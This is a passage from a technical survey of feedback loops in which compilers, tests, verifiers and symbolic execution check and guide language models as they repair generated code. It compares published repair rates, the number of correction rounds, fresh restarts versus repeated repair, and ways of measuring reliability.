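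However, the model was repairing short structured answers, not programs, and a counterexample can almost reveal the correct answer. For example, one requirement is that an alarm must sound if a bolus (a single large dose of fluid) is active and more than 400 millilitres have gone in. If the question describes a bolus of 450 millilitres and the model answers that the alarm stays off, any counterexample will show the alarm on, so the model only has to change "off" to "on". For a program, a counterexample shows the right result for one input, and the model still has to find a change that works for all inputs. The increase from 80.0% to 98.5% is therefore probably larger than a builder should expect with code.

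### When more detail doesn't help

Ding tested which fields mattered by giving a model one attempt at each of 600 programs with planted faults. The reports either included or omitted two fields: the smallest set of events that proves the fault, and the fault's location in the code.

| Fields in the report | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Neither | 85.00% |
| Location only | 83.67% |
| Events only | 82.67% |
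| Both | 84.17% |

Neither field helped. Ding attributes the gain in the 600-failure test to the whole procedure, including the named requirement, the exact difference from the expected value and the rechecking after each attempt. The first two remain plausible causes, but the rechecking is an unlikely one, because the model had the same number of attempts and program runs with both kinds of report.

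The planted faults may also have been too easy to repair for either field to make a visible difference. The model repaired 85% of them with neither field, and Ding's fixed rules had repaired every planted fault in the other experiment. Strudel programs are short, so knowing the location saves the model little searching.

Locations seem more useful in longer code. In *VeriPilot* (2026), a system for debugging chip designs written in Verilog, giving the model the true location of the bug significantly improved repairs. Its developers suggest that the location keeps the model from having to search for the bug or rewriting correct code. Adding a correct reference model of the design helped further, and stronger language models gained more from this evidence. But the experiment supplied the true locations, while a real checker has to find them and may point to the wrong line. In the TextWorld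 experiment, a location without the valid alternatives wasn't enough.

Counterexamples don't always help. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes VerIbMC, which uses locally run models to find loop invariants for C programs. Adding raw counterexamples from the verifier to the prompt didn't improve results and often made them worse, particularly with smaller models. The paper gives no figures for this.

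VerIbMC's usual feedback is a list of conditions that the verifier has proved, disproved or failed to decide. In one example, the program is:

```c
int x = 1, y = nondet();   /* y can start with any value */
while (x <= 10) { y = 10 - x; x++; }
assert(y < 10);
```

The model proposed the invariant `y == 0 && (x == 1 || y + x == 11)`, which is wrong because `y` can have any value before the loop starts. VerIbMC split the proposal at the `&&` and checked each part. It disproved the first part but proved the second, which, with the facts it had already established, was enough to complete the proof. If the proof had still been incomplete, the next prompt would have listed both results.

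Pirzada and colleagues offer two explanations for the counterexamples' poor performance: they made the prompt longer, and they added little to the list of disproved conditions. An older experiment supports the second explanation. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) gave models 420 incorrect invariants to repair. When the report included only the failed condition, GPT-4o repaired 6% and Mistral-large 4%. When it also included the values that caused the failure, the repair rates rose to 16% and 7%. So counterexamples helped when the report contained little else, though most repairs still failed.

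A counterexample to an invariant is also different from a failing input. To test an invariant, the verifier starts from any state that satisfies it and checks whether one pass through the loop preserves it. The program may never reach the state the verifier finds, in which case the counterexample reveals a gap in the proof but not an error in the program. A replayed counterexample, like the one in the buffer report, doesn't have this problem. So the VerIbMC result is stronger evidence against pasting a verifier's raw output into the prompt than against giving the model a failing input.

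Even a real failing input can lead to a narrow repair. In one of Akhond and colleagues' examples, an invariant failed for *n* = −1. The model's next version handled −1 but failed for −2, and the one after that handled −2 but failed elsewhere. Eventually the model returned to an earlier invariant and repeated the same repairs. *ExVerus* (2026), which repairs proofs for Rust programs, uses several counterexamples at once to help the model recognize the general pattern. It also expresses them in terms of the source code, because the verifier's messages are often too vague to reveal the cause. A loop that stores old counterexamples as tests can easily list them in each new report.

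Explanations in plain English have given mixed results. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used CodeQL, which searches source code for security weaknesses without running it. They gave eight models either CodeQL's original message or a longer version in which GPT-4o explained the risk and how to fix it. The table shows the average drop in the share of programs containing the weakness that each task was designed to test.

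| Benchmark | Original message | Message with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT | 1.7 points | 2.9 points |
| SecurityEval | 4.7 points | 5.8 points |
| CyberSecEval | 5.5 points | 4.2 points |

Yan and colleagues attribute the CyberSecEval result to weaker models, which may carry out only part of a long set of instructions. That fits StarCoder2-15B, whose improvement shrank from 10.9 to 4.0 points when it received explanations. But CodeLlama-7B, one of the smaller models, did better with explanations, and GPT-4o did about equally well with or without them. Length alone probably isn't the cause, because the explanations averaged about 300 words on this benchmark and 240 to 250 on the others. The number of errors may matter more. Programs for CyberSecEval contained more kinds of weakness (3.6 on average, compared with 2.8), so models had to make more changes in a single attempt.

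One way to avoid this is to report fewer errors at a time. When a verifier finds several errors in a Rust program, *VeruSteer* (2026) selects one type of error and gives the model only the first message of that type, but a program with many errors may then need more rounds.

Some models gain little from any report. In *AlgoVeri* (2026), the strongest models improved steadily with feedback from the verifier, but GPT-OSS-120B did no better with feedback than with new attempts from scratch that used the same amount of computation. A builder should therefore test each report format on the model that will receive it, and compare the results with fresh attempts made without a report.

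### Showing the contract before the first attempt

If naming a broken requirement helps the model repair a program, it might seem sensible to show the model the whole contract at the start. Ding tested this with 200 requests and four models, three times each:

| What the model received | Programs that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 556 of 2,400 (23.17%) |
| The request and the correct contract | 448 of 2,400 (18.67%) |
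| The request and an automatically extracted contract | 421 of 2,400 (17.54%) |

The correct contract made the results worse. According to Ding, these requests already included every requirement, so the contract added no information and only gave the model a second version to reconcile with the first and translate into code. After a failure, the report does give the model new information about what its program actually did.

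The results for individual requirements partly support this explanation. With the contract, programs met the tempo requirement 15.58 points less often. The contract spreads tempo over several fields because musical beats and Strudel's cycles are different units, and the model has to convert between them. Programs met the rules for timing grids and pitch, which are simpler to translate, 8.75 and 4.08 points more often. Few of the automatically extracted contracts matched the intended requirements, yet they did only about one point worse than the correct contracts, so the models may not have relied much on the details of either.

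But the effect varied between models. GPT-5.6-terra lost 11.83 points, while GLM-5.2's results hardly changed. Ding also didn't test contracts of different lengths or layouts, which would be needed to confirm the explanation. The result may not apply to vague requests, where a contract would give the model information it doesn't have. If the request is explicit, a builder can start by giving the contract only to the checker and quoting the relevant part when a program breaks it.

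### Errors that produce no message

When a program crashes, the loop can return the error message to the model, but a program that runs without crashing and does the wrong thing, like the faulty buffer check, produces no error message to return.

Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, measured how common such silent errors are when language models translate problems from English into formal specifications. The specifications describe logic puzzles, scheduling and optimization problems, and planning tasks for a solver or planner, so they differ from ordinary programs. Of 1,495 incorrect specifications, 1,230 (82.3%) ran without raising an error. The share is still about 81% after excluding 116 cases in which the benchmark's problem descriptions were faulty.

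A model asked to review its own work may "correct" something that was already right. In these experiments, a round of self-review broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%), more than it repaired.

Vaccarino and colleagues' system, DRAGO, generates its reports with fixed rules instead. It has no correct answer to compare with, so it looks for signs of trouble in the specification, the problem description and the solver's behaviour:

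| Check | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| Does the specification follow the required form? | it uses a relation with the wrong number of arguments |
| What happens when the solver runs variations of it? | the constraints have no solution, and removing one block at a time shows which ones conflict |
| Does it match the problem description? | the description mentions five objects, but the specification declares four |

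Each finding includes the kind of error, the part affected, the evidence and a suggested repair. The model then rewrites the specification. DRAGO keeps the new version only if it runs, has fewer serious findings than the old one and passes further checks, such as one that no part of the goal has been dropped. Otherwise, it restores the old version.

Across four models and five benchmarks, DRAGO raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 percentage points over the first attempt and was 8.7 points more accurate than self-review. It broke 110 of 8,528 correct specifications (1.3%).

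Both the reports and the rule for accepting rewrites contributed to this. When self-review used the same acceptance rule, it improved by only 1.1 points on average and remained 7.1 points behind DRAGO, so the rule couldn't make up for poor reports. Without the rule, DRAGO's accuracy fell by 5.1 points on logic puzzles and by less on the other tasks. The rule is necessary because the findings include many false alarms. On logic puzzles with the two Claude models, DRAGO raised a serious finding for 95.3% of wrong specifications but also for 42.6% of correct ones. The rule rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

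DRAGO's main weakness is that it can miss omissions. A specification that leaves out a constraint may still run normally, so the checker needs a reference that includes that constraint to catch the omission reliably.

Each kind of specification also needed its own rules, which Vaccarino and colleagues derived from failures on a separate set of problems. A builder could try something similar for ordinary code with no reference. For example, symbolic execution can identify a branch that no input can reach, and a simpler analysis can find an argument that never affects the result. Either may be harmless, so the report should describe it as a suspicion, and the loop should keep the old version unless the new one removes the finding and still passes every other check.

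## Setting the number of correction rounds

Some candidates will never pass, however good the error reports are, so the loop needs a limit. SymDec allows three patches, while other tools allow five or ten. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) found that developers of such tools rarely give evidence for the limit they choose. The right limit depends mostly on the kinds of errors in the candidates and how long each check takes.

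### Why published results differ so much

Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, trained a model to rewrite compiled C functions so that the program computes an argument only if it needs the value. Alive2, a checker that uses a solver to compare two versions of LLVM code, checked each rewrite and returned diagnostics when one failed. In the test set, 19 programs failed at first, and the correction loop fixed all of them in 2 to 9 rounds (mean 5.32, standard deviation 2.08). Most took four to six rounds, so a limit of three would have left most of them uncorrected.

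Ding's follow-up test on 192 requests for music programs went much worse, with only 17 repairs by the better model in up to eight attempts per program. (Ding also recorded the results after one, three and five attempts, but shows them only on a graph.)

| | Compiler rewrites | Music programs |
|---|---|---|
| Cases counted | 19 programs that failed at first | all 192 requests |
| Initial errors | 17 programs had only syntax errors; 2 also behaved wrongly | 77 had the wrong output format, 48 gave incomplete traces and 67 broke a musical requirement |
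| Corrected | 19 (100%) | 17 (8.9%) |

Part of the contrast comes from which cases are counted. The 77 music programs in the wrong format count as failures, although the loop never tried to repair them. Among the 67 programs that ran but broke a requirement, the success rate was 25%.

The rest probably comes from the kind of error. A parser can usually locate a syntax error, and the model can fix it without reconsidering what the program should do. A program that runs but gives the wrong result is harder to repair. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) had seven models repair short Python programs. They fixed about 77% of the errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45% of the failures where the program returned a wrong answer. Singh and colleagues' model also changed fewer functions than the optimizer it had learned from, and an unchanged function always passes an equivalence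 check.

A common rule of thumb is to stop after two rounds. *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (Blinn, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an early version of it. Blinn and colleagues had GPT-4 fill gaps in programs written in Hazel, a little-known functional language, and returned any syntax and type errors. Each round lengthened the prompt, and GPT-4's context window had room for about five rounds. They noticed that two were often enough to remove the errors, so they stopped there to save time. Their experiment compared this limit only with no correction and covered only errors that a compiler can find, so it is weak support for stopping after two rounds when code compiles but gives wrong results.

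### How quickly repairs stop working

Suppose 1,000 programs fail their first check. If each round fixes half of the programs that still fail, three rounds fix 875 of them, and ten rounds fix all but one.

But the chance of success usually falls with each round. If it drops from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the first round fixes 500 programs, the second fixes 125 of the remaining 500, and the third fixes about 47 of the remaining 375, for a total of 67.2%. If the chance kept halving, even unlimited rounds would fix only about 71%.

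Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured this decline for 18 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They fitted the results to an exponential curve:

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ *e*^(−λ*t*)

Here *E*(*t*) is the effectiveness of attempt *t*, *E*₀ is the share of problems the model solves on the first attempt, and λ is the decay rate. If λ is 0.69, effectiveness halves with each attempt. The median λ for the 17 models with enough data was 0.76, at which each attempt is about 47% as effective as the one before. Adnan and Kuhn say that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

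The curve is a rough guide. It fit three models poorly, including a version of GPT-4. It also starts with the first generation, so the first drop compares writing a program with repairing one. The models are old, and the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved every problem within about two attempts, leaving too few failures to fit a curve.

Arimbur's results give the share of problems solved after each round, which allows a more direct calculation. The table averages the seven models' results on 257 short Python problems and shows the share of remaining failures that each round fixed.

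| Repair round | Problems still unsolved before it | Share of these that it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0% | 45% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 19% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 13% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 4% |

Three rounds fixed 62% of the initial failures, close to the 67.2% in the example where the chance of a fix falls each round. The fourth round added only about 1.5 points. The first round used about two model calls for each program it fixed, and the fourth used about 25. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 64% of its failures and Llama 3.1 8B fixed 25%.

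Arimbur's settings may exaggerate the decline. The models always output the most likely next token, and each prompt contained only the problem, the latest program and its error. If a model returned the same program twice, the next prompt would be identical, and the loop would repeat itself. Some randomness in the output avoids this.

Kiecker and colleagues allowed up to ten correction rounds in six setups, using three inexpensive models to write code, write tests or translate programs. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and almost none came after the fifth to seventh. How the gains tapered off depended more on the tool than on the model.

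In one of their comparisons, the first repair round raised the number of solved tasks by 4.6% when the initial prompt included the tests and by 871% when it left them out. The larger gain came mostly from the error report, which gave the model information it had needed from the start. A builder who gives the contract only to the checker should therefore plan for at least one repair round.

Later rounds may succeed less often because the model fixes the easy errors first, and another approach might then do no better. The model may also be stuck on its first idea, in which case it makes sense to discard the failed program.

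### Repairing again or starting again

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) describes a later experiment on problems where four Qwen2.5 models had failed after one attempt and five repairs. The experiment compared two ways of using six more calls on each problem. The first requested six new programs from scratch, and the second ran the repair loop again with better reports that showed the values of the program's variables during the failing test.

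| Problem set | Failures tried again | Solved by fresh starts | Solved with the new reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) |

(The paper's abstract gives 26.7% for the new reports on BigCodeBench, but the counts come to 29.5%.)

The fresh starts show that the models could solve many of the abandoned problems. In the original loop on BigCodeBench, the models returned exactly the same code in 28% of repairs, which wasted those rounds. With the new reports, this fell to 8%.

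On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming problems, the new reports didn't help. Some of its tests are hidden, and when one of those fails, the loop can give the model no details beyond the failure. The reports made no difference on the visible tests either. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that the models had often chosen the wrong algorithm, in which case the recorded values only show that algorithm running as written.

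Fresh starts seem to suit smaller models best. On BigCodeBench, they solved 26% of the smallest model's failures and 16% of the largest model's, while the new reports solved between 27% and 33% at every size. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found a similar pattern on another set of Python problems, with eight attempts for each:

| Model size | Solved with fresh starts | Solved with repairs | Output tokens, fresh starts and repairs |
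|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9% | 68.8% | 63,000 and 129,000 |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 73.5% | 76,000 and 84,000 |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 81.0% | 49,000 and 55,000 |

The repair reports in this test gave the failing input, the expected value and the observed value, much like a solver's counterexample. The smallest model still did better without seeing its failed program. Arimbur likewise concluded that repair becomes more worthwhile as models improve.

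The failed program itself may hold a model back. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) tested models that write formal proofs. The next attempt was much more similar to the failed proof when the prompt included that proof (0.50, where 1 means identical) than when it didn't (0.29). Adding the verifier's message didn't change this. Repair solved fewer problems than independent attempts, and the gap grew when the comparison counted the tokens needed to reread the failed proofs.

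The two approaches can also be combined within a fixed number of attempts. Adnan and Kuhn (2025) cleared the conversation when a model's effectiveness was expected to have fallen by 50% or 80%, keeping the total at six attempts. With the earlier restart, Llama 3.1 8B's final score rose from 72.6% to 82.3%. All nine models improved with at least one restart time, but Codestral and Devstral did slightly worse with the earlier one. Several of the gains were only one or two problems.

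A fresh start is most useful if it leads to a different solution. *Blueprint2Code* describes a system that ranks several plans before writing code. After five failed repairs, the system starts over from the next-best plan.

A builder can decide when to restart by comparing the success rate of the next repair with that of a fresh start on the same programs. In the 2026 experiment, a single fresh call solved 9.4% of the BigCodeBench problems that the loop had failed to solve. If a fourth repair fixed only 4% of them, as in Arimbur's data, it would be better to use that call for a fresh start. The builder should measure both rates on the actual task, since these two figures come from different problem sets.

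### Generating several candidates at once

A system can also request many candidates at once and keep the first that passes. This takes less time because the candidates don't depend on one another, but none of them benefits from an error report.

Extra attempts can help much less than they would if each were independent. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, translate 200 programs from C to Rust. With one candidate per program, 15.5% of the translations compiled. If every candidate had an independent 15.5% chance of compiling, 32 candidates would give a 99.5% chance of success, but the actual rate was 44.5%. When the model added type annotations to JavaScript programs to turn them into TypeScript, the rate stayed at 7.0% no matter how many candidates it wrote, because it kept leaving out the same annotations.

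Symbolic execution also has to check each surviving candidate, which can take a minute or more per program. It makes sense to compile and test all the candidates first, discard duplicates, and then run symbolic execution on the survivors one at a time.

### Checking while the model writes

An early mistake can affect all the code that follows. Zhou and colleagues' method, Decoding Time Verification, therefore checks a program while the model is still writing it:

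1. The model writes until it reaches the end of a statement, block or function.
2. The system temporarily closes any open brackets and runs the compiler on the unfinished program.
3. If the code passes, the system saves that point and the model continues.
4. If it fails, the system deletes the last statement, adds the compiler's message to the prompt and has the model try again.
5. If the same error keeps returning, the system deletes the whole block or function instead.
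6. After a fixed number of failures, the system stops and passes the code to an ordinary repair loop.

Step 5 is necessary because the cause of an error may come before the line that the compiler reports:

```rust
consume(message);          // gives message away
println!("{}", message);   // error: message is no longer available
```

Rewriting the second line can't fix this. The model has to change the first to `consume(message.clone())`, which gives away a copy.

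Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 300 C programs and 150 JavaScript programs, comparing it with checking only finished programs. Both repair loops had the same limit on output tokens. The table gives the share of translations that passed the compiler and, for TypeScript, a check for missing type annotations.

| | C to Rust | JavaScript to TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, checked at the end | 16.3% | 4.7% |
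| One attempt, checked while writing | 47.0% | 21.3% |
| Repair loop, checked at the end | 72.3% | 33.3% |
| Repair loop, checked while writing | 82.0% | 46.0% |

The new method also used about 25% fewer tokens on average when translating C to Rust. Its advantage was smaller for stronger models. Qwen3-30B improved from 92% to 97% on C to Rust, while Gemma 4 reached 93.5% with the ordinary loop and did no better with the new method.

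However, only 8.3% of the Rust translations behaved like the original C programs in every test, compared with 9.3% for the ordinary loop. This difference could be due to chance, so there is no sign that the extra translations that compiled were correct. The system ran only the compiler while the model was writing, so it had no information about how the translations behaved.

A builder could add a symbolic comparison at the end of each function, the earliest point when there is a complete result to compare with the reference. The method requires control over how the model generates each token, so Zhou and colleagues could use only models with public weights. With models available only through a company's interface, a builder can get part of the benefit by requesting one function at a time.

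### Trying fixed rules first

A repair that doesn't call the model takes the least computation. In Ding's test on 1,200 faulty music programs, described in the previous section, trying fixed rules first avoided 78.7% of the model calls and raised the repair rate by almost six percentage points.

But almost all the extra repairs were among the 936 programs with planted faults, where the rules fixed every program and the model alone fixed about 93%. For the other 264 programs, whose faults had arisen naturally, Ding's figures work out to 158 repairs with the rules first and 154 without them. The rules saved many calls but added hardly any repairs in this second group.

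Formatting errors are good candidates for fixed rules. Models often surround their code with explanations, which a short script can usually remove. Arimbur used such a script, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning text still sometimes interfered. The model solved 73.2% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt and 90.2% after four repairs, but some of those repairs may have fixed the format rather than the code. Builders should count format repairs separately, because including them makes the loop seem better at debugging than it is.

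### When to stop

The checker, not the model, decides when a program is finished. The loop also needs a response to each way in which it can get stuck:

| What happens | What the loop should do |
|---|---|
| The checker returns "satisfied" for this exact version | accept it and stop |
| The checker runs out of time and returns "unknown" | allow more time or check a smaller range of inputs, and don't report an error to the model |
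| The model returns a version it has already tried | skip the check and start again from the original request |
| The same error remains after two repairs | have the model rewrite a larger part of the code, then start again if that fails |
| A repair breaks something that worked before | restore the earlier version and tell the model what broke |
| The checker fails without a usable error message | stop and alert the builder |
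| The budget runs out | return "unresolved" |

The loop can detect repeated versions by removing comments and spacing, then comparing the code with every earlier candidate. Comparing it with only the last one would miss repeats when a model alternates between two wrong versions.

Repeated errors can be hard to recognize because a solver may return different counterexamples for the same bug. For a faulty buffer check, it may return offset 1 in one round and offset 100 in the next. The loop should therefore compare the broken rule and its location across rounds, and rerun the old counterexamples. If those now pass and a new one fails, the model may be making progress, or it may be adding a special case for each input.

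A rejected repair should still count towards the limit. *VeruSteer*, the repair system for Rust proofs, counts a round even when it keeps none of the model's changes, so the loop always ends. It also stops if it can't identify any error type in the verifier's output.

With more rounds, an imperfect checker is also more likely to accept a wrong program. Astrogator, for example, accepted about 8% of incorrect programs. If each wrong candidate independently had that chance of being accepted, the checker would accept at least one of three 22% of the time, and at least one of ten 57% of the time. In practice the candidates resemble one another, so the risk may grow more slowly. KEN's results are consistent with this concern: feedback from the kernel's verifier alone tripled the rate of wrong acceptances. A builder with a weak contract should improve it before allowing more rounds.

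A limit of about ten rounds is reasonable for syntax and compiler errors. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, each check took 2.46 milliseconds on average, so nine rounds added only about 22 milliseconds of checking, though each round also needed a new response from the model. For wrong results, a sensible starting point is to try two or three repairs before starting over, with six to eight model calls in total. The loop should also limit tokens and running time, because one round can involve a long response or a slow symbolic run.

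The builder can record which round fixed each program and how many programs were still failing before each round, then replace these values with measured ones after a few hundred tasks. The average number of rounds among successful repairs isn't enough, because it leaves out the programs the loop never fixed.

When the loop returns "unresolved", it should include the best version so far, the counterexamples on which that version still fails, and the requirements it already meets, so that a programmer can continue from there. The loop should never return the last candidate as if it had passed.

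## Measuring how much more reliable the code becomes

When a paper reports that a correction loop makes code more reliable, "more reliable" may mean that more candidates pass the tests, that the checker finds more of the errors the tests miss, or that a larger share of the accepted programs are correct. A loop may improve one of these while making another worse.

*Beyond QASecClaw* (2026) reports a test in which a language model judged whether each of 32 Java programs satisfied a given property, with and without the output of JBMC, a bounded model checker. The figures are averages over three runs, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

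| | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | Wrong, as share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12.7 | 1 | 18.3 | 7% |
| Model with JBMC's output | 22.0 | 7 | 3.0 | 24% |

The number of correct answers rose by almost three-quarters, but users had much less reason to trust the answers they received. The lower reliability may be partly because the model was given JBMC's raw output without the results of replaying its counterexamples. On a larger set of programs, 25 of JBMC's counterexamples recurred when the researchers ran the real program and 12 did not.

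### SymDec's loop as a whole

Hu and colleagues measured all three gains in their experiments on SymDec, which repairs decompiled C code. They took 60 functions from each of two collections, DecompileBench and ExeBench. They compiled each function for two types of processor at four optimization levels, which gave 960 tasks, and ran the loop three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The percentages below are shares of all tasks, including those where the loop failed.

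| | DecompileBench | ExeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra's raw output compiled | 10.8% | 18.8% |
| Ghidra's raw output passed all ten tests | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Final candidate compiled | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Final candidate passed all ten tests | 98.8% | 95.6% |

Across both collections, the share of programs that passed the tests rose from about 13% to 97.2%, mostly because more of the code compiled. Nearly all of Ghidra's programs that compiled also passed the tests. The rest didn't compile, mainly because Ghidra writes C with invented types such as `undefined4`. SymDec defines these types before the model edits anything, but the 13% baseline doesn't include the definitions, so some of the rise came from adding them and not from the model or the solver.

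The final candidates that passed the tests also went through symbolic comparison with the original binary:

| Result of the comparison | DecompileBench | ExeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, no difference found | 50.2% | 62.7% |
| Unfinished, no difference found so far | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Ran out of time | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| Confirmed difference | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Other | 1.8% | 2.8% |

SymDec's symbolic check therefore had its full effect on 56.5% of all tasks. In these tasks, the loop produced a program that passed the tests, and the comparison ran to completion.

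The tasks probably favour the method somewhat. Hu and colleagues kept only functions that compiled for both processors and whose tests they could replay, which may have excluded functions that depend on their surroundings. The 960 tasks also include each function eight times, so they provide less independent evidence than 960 different functions would.

### What the symbolic feedback adds

To isolate the effect of the feedback, Hu and colleagues saved candidates that compiled but failed at least one test. The model then tried to repair each candidate once with only the failed tests, once with the failed tests and fuzzing results, and once with the failed tests and symbolic comparison results.

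| Feedback | Passed all ten tests afterwards | Confirmed difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | 90.1% ± 1.7 | 11.3% |
| Test results and fuzzing | 90.7% ± 0.6 | 9.3% |
| Test results and symbolic comparison | 93.3% ± 2.0 | 6.3% |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations over three repetitions. Test results alone were enough for nine out of ten candidates. Symbolic feedback added 3.2 points, about a third of the remaining failures.

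Three repetitions are too few to be sure of a gain this size. The standard deviations imply a standard error of about 1.5 points for the difference, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +7 points. The gain on each collection (2.1 points on DecompileBench and 3.8 on ExeBench) is smaller than the standard deviation of the group that saw only test results. The true effect is probably positive, since both collections show a gain, but it could easily be one point or six. Counting the candidates that only one kind of feedback repaired would give stronger evidence, because every group started from the same candidates. Hu and colleagues report only the group averages.

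The ten tests are also an imperfect measure of reliability. The model had seen which of them failed, and for DecompileBench the researchers generated the test inputs with angr, the same engine that produces the symbolic feedback.

The last column of the table comes from a check that depends less on the tests. A DeepSeek model outside the loop compared each repaired program with the original source code and proposed inputs on which they might differ. Hu and colleagues counted a difference only if they could reproduce it by running the programs. This check can still miss errors.

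On DecompileBench, 3.0% of the programs repaired with test feedback failed a test, but 11.5% had a confirmed difference. If both figures cover the same programs, at least 8.5% passed every test and were still wrong. With symbolic feedback, the corresponding minimum is 3.7%. This is the best evidence in the study that symbolic feedback makes passing programs more trustworthy, although Hu and colleagues give no standard deviations for the confirmed differences. The same subtraction doesn't work for ExeBench, because more programs there failed a test than had a confirmed difference.

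In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues measured how many hidden errors the checker finds. They took the first candidate in each run that passed all ten tests and searched it for differences from the original. The symbolic engine had 60 seconds for each of the two binaries, and a fuzzer without access to the source code had 120 seconds.

| Confirmed differences found in | Symbolic comparison | Fuzzing |
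|---|---|---|
| DecompileBench | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| ExeBench | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Both | 4.5% | 2.4% |

Symbolic comparison found nearly twice as many errors as the other method, but both figures are minimums because nobody knows how many errors both methods missed. By the end of the full loop, only about 0.9% of tasks had a passing candidate with a confirmed difference. The loop seems to have repaired most of the hidden errors it found, though in some cases the comparison may instead have run out of time on a later version of the program.

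Hu and colleagues didn't run the full loop without symbolic feedback, so we don't know how many of the final passes would disappear without the solver. The rise from 13% to 97.2% measures the combined effect of everything SymDec does, and the 3.2 points come from one round on candidates that had already failed.

### Loops that use compilers and tests

Feedback loops without symbolic execution also raise pass rates considerably. In *LLMLOOP*, Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that repairs Java code in stages. They had GPT-4o-mini attempt 164 problems ten times each and tested the code with hidden tests after every stage.

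| After this stage | Problems solved (average of ten runs) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 117.5 | |
| Compiler errors | 125.3 | 7.8 |
| Supplied example tests | 130.4 | 5.1 |
| Static analysis for common programming flaws | 130.5 | 0.1 |
| Tests written by the model | 132.5 | 2.0 |
| Tests generated by the tool EvoSuite | 132.6 | 0.1 |

The success rate rose from 71.65% to 80.85%, and half of the gain came from the compiler. EvoSuite added almost nothing because it derives the expected outputs from the program under test, so if the program is wrong, the tests check for the wrong answer.

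The hidden tests are a strength of this experiment, but the baseline is weak. It called the model once, while each stage of the loop could call it up to five times. Ravi and colleagues also report the share of problems that at least one of the ten runs solved, which was 76.22% without the loop and 90.24% with it. This isn't a fair comparison with extra attempts, because the baseline used a temperature of 0 (the setting for the least random output) and its ten programs were often nearly identical, while the loop raised the temperature whenever errors persisted.

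In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) had four open models write and repair short C programs. The models repaired 59% of the incorrect programs when given the failed tests, and 89% of the unsafe programs when given warnings from Infer, Meta's static analyser. Infer can miss real faults, so a program without warnings isn't necessarily safe.

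These percentages aren't directly comparable with SymDec's 97.2%, because SymDec starts from a decompiled version of the correct program and has the original binary to compare with, while the Java and C loops start from an English description. In all the experiments, compilers and ordinary tests account for most of the rise in pass rates. A solver matters more for errors that produce no message and pass the tests.

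### What counts as a fix

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examines 86,726 programs that crashed or failed to compile. Seven models wrote them in C, C++, Java and Rust to solve programming-contest problems. For some of these programs, the models received the test results and had up to two more attempts. The table shows the outcome by type of error. For crashes, the first column counts programs that still crashed or no longer compiled, and the ranges cover the eight types of crash listed in the paper.

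| Original error | Error remained | Error gone, but tests failed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
| Incompatible types | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Crashes | 62.5–75.3% | 20.1–33.9% | 3.6–9.9% |

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that feedback reliably fixes surface errors such as missing imports, but not structural ones such as incompatible types, reading outside an array or infinite recursion. Their figures support the claim about structural errors better than the one about surface errors. Feedback removed the missing import in 80% of cases, but only 12% of the programs then passed, because the others had further errors that the compiler message had hidden.

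*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) seems to show the opposite. It reports that models fixed 15 of 17 compiler errors in Java and 24 of 29 crashes in Python, but it counts an error as fixed if the next version passed more tests than the last one, even if it still failed some. Even by this measure, models fixed only about a third of wrong answers and a fifth of programs that ran too slowly. This definition makes the two studies' percentages impossible to compare, though it doesn't explain the whole gap, because the studies also used different models and problems.

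Counting error messages also misses errors that produce none. In Nogueira and colleagues' collection, numeric overflow caused 44% of the crashes in Rust and 5% of those in C. A Rust program built in debug mode stops on overflow, while a C program usually continues with the wrong number. The faulty buffer check from the first section would crash on the solver's input in a Rust debug build. In C it returns "accept", so a study of this kind wouldn't include it.

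### Comparing repair with fresh attempts

A model that gets a second attempt will solve more problems even if the feedback is useless, because its output varies. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) accounted for this in their baseline by letting the same model write one more program from scratch for every repair the loop made.

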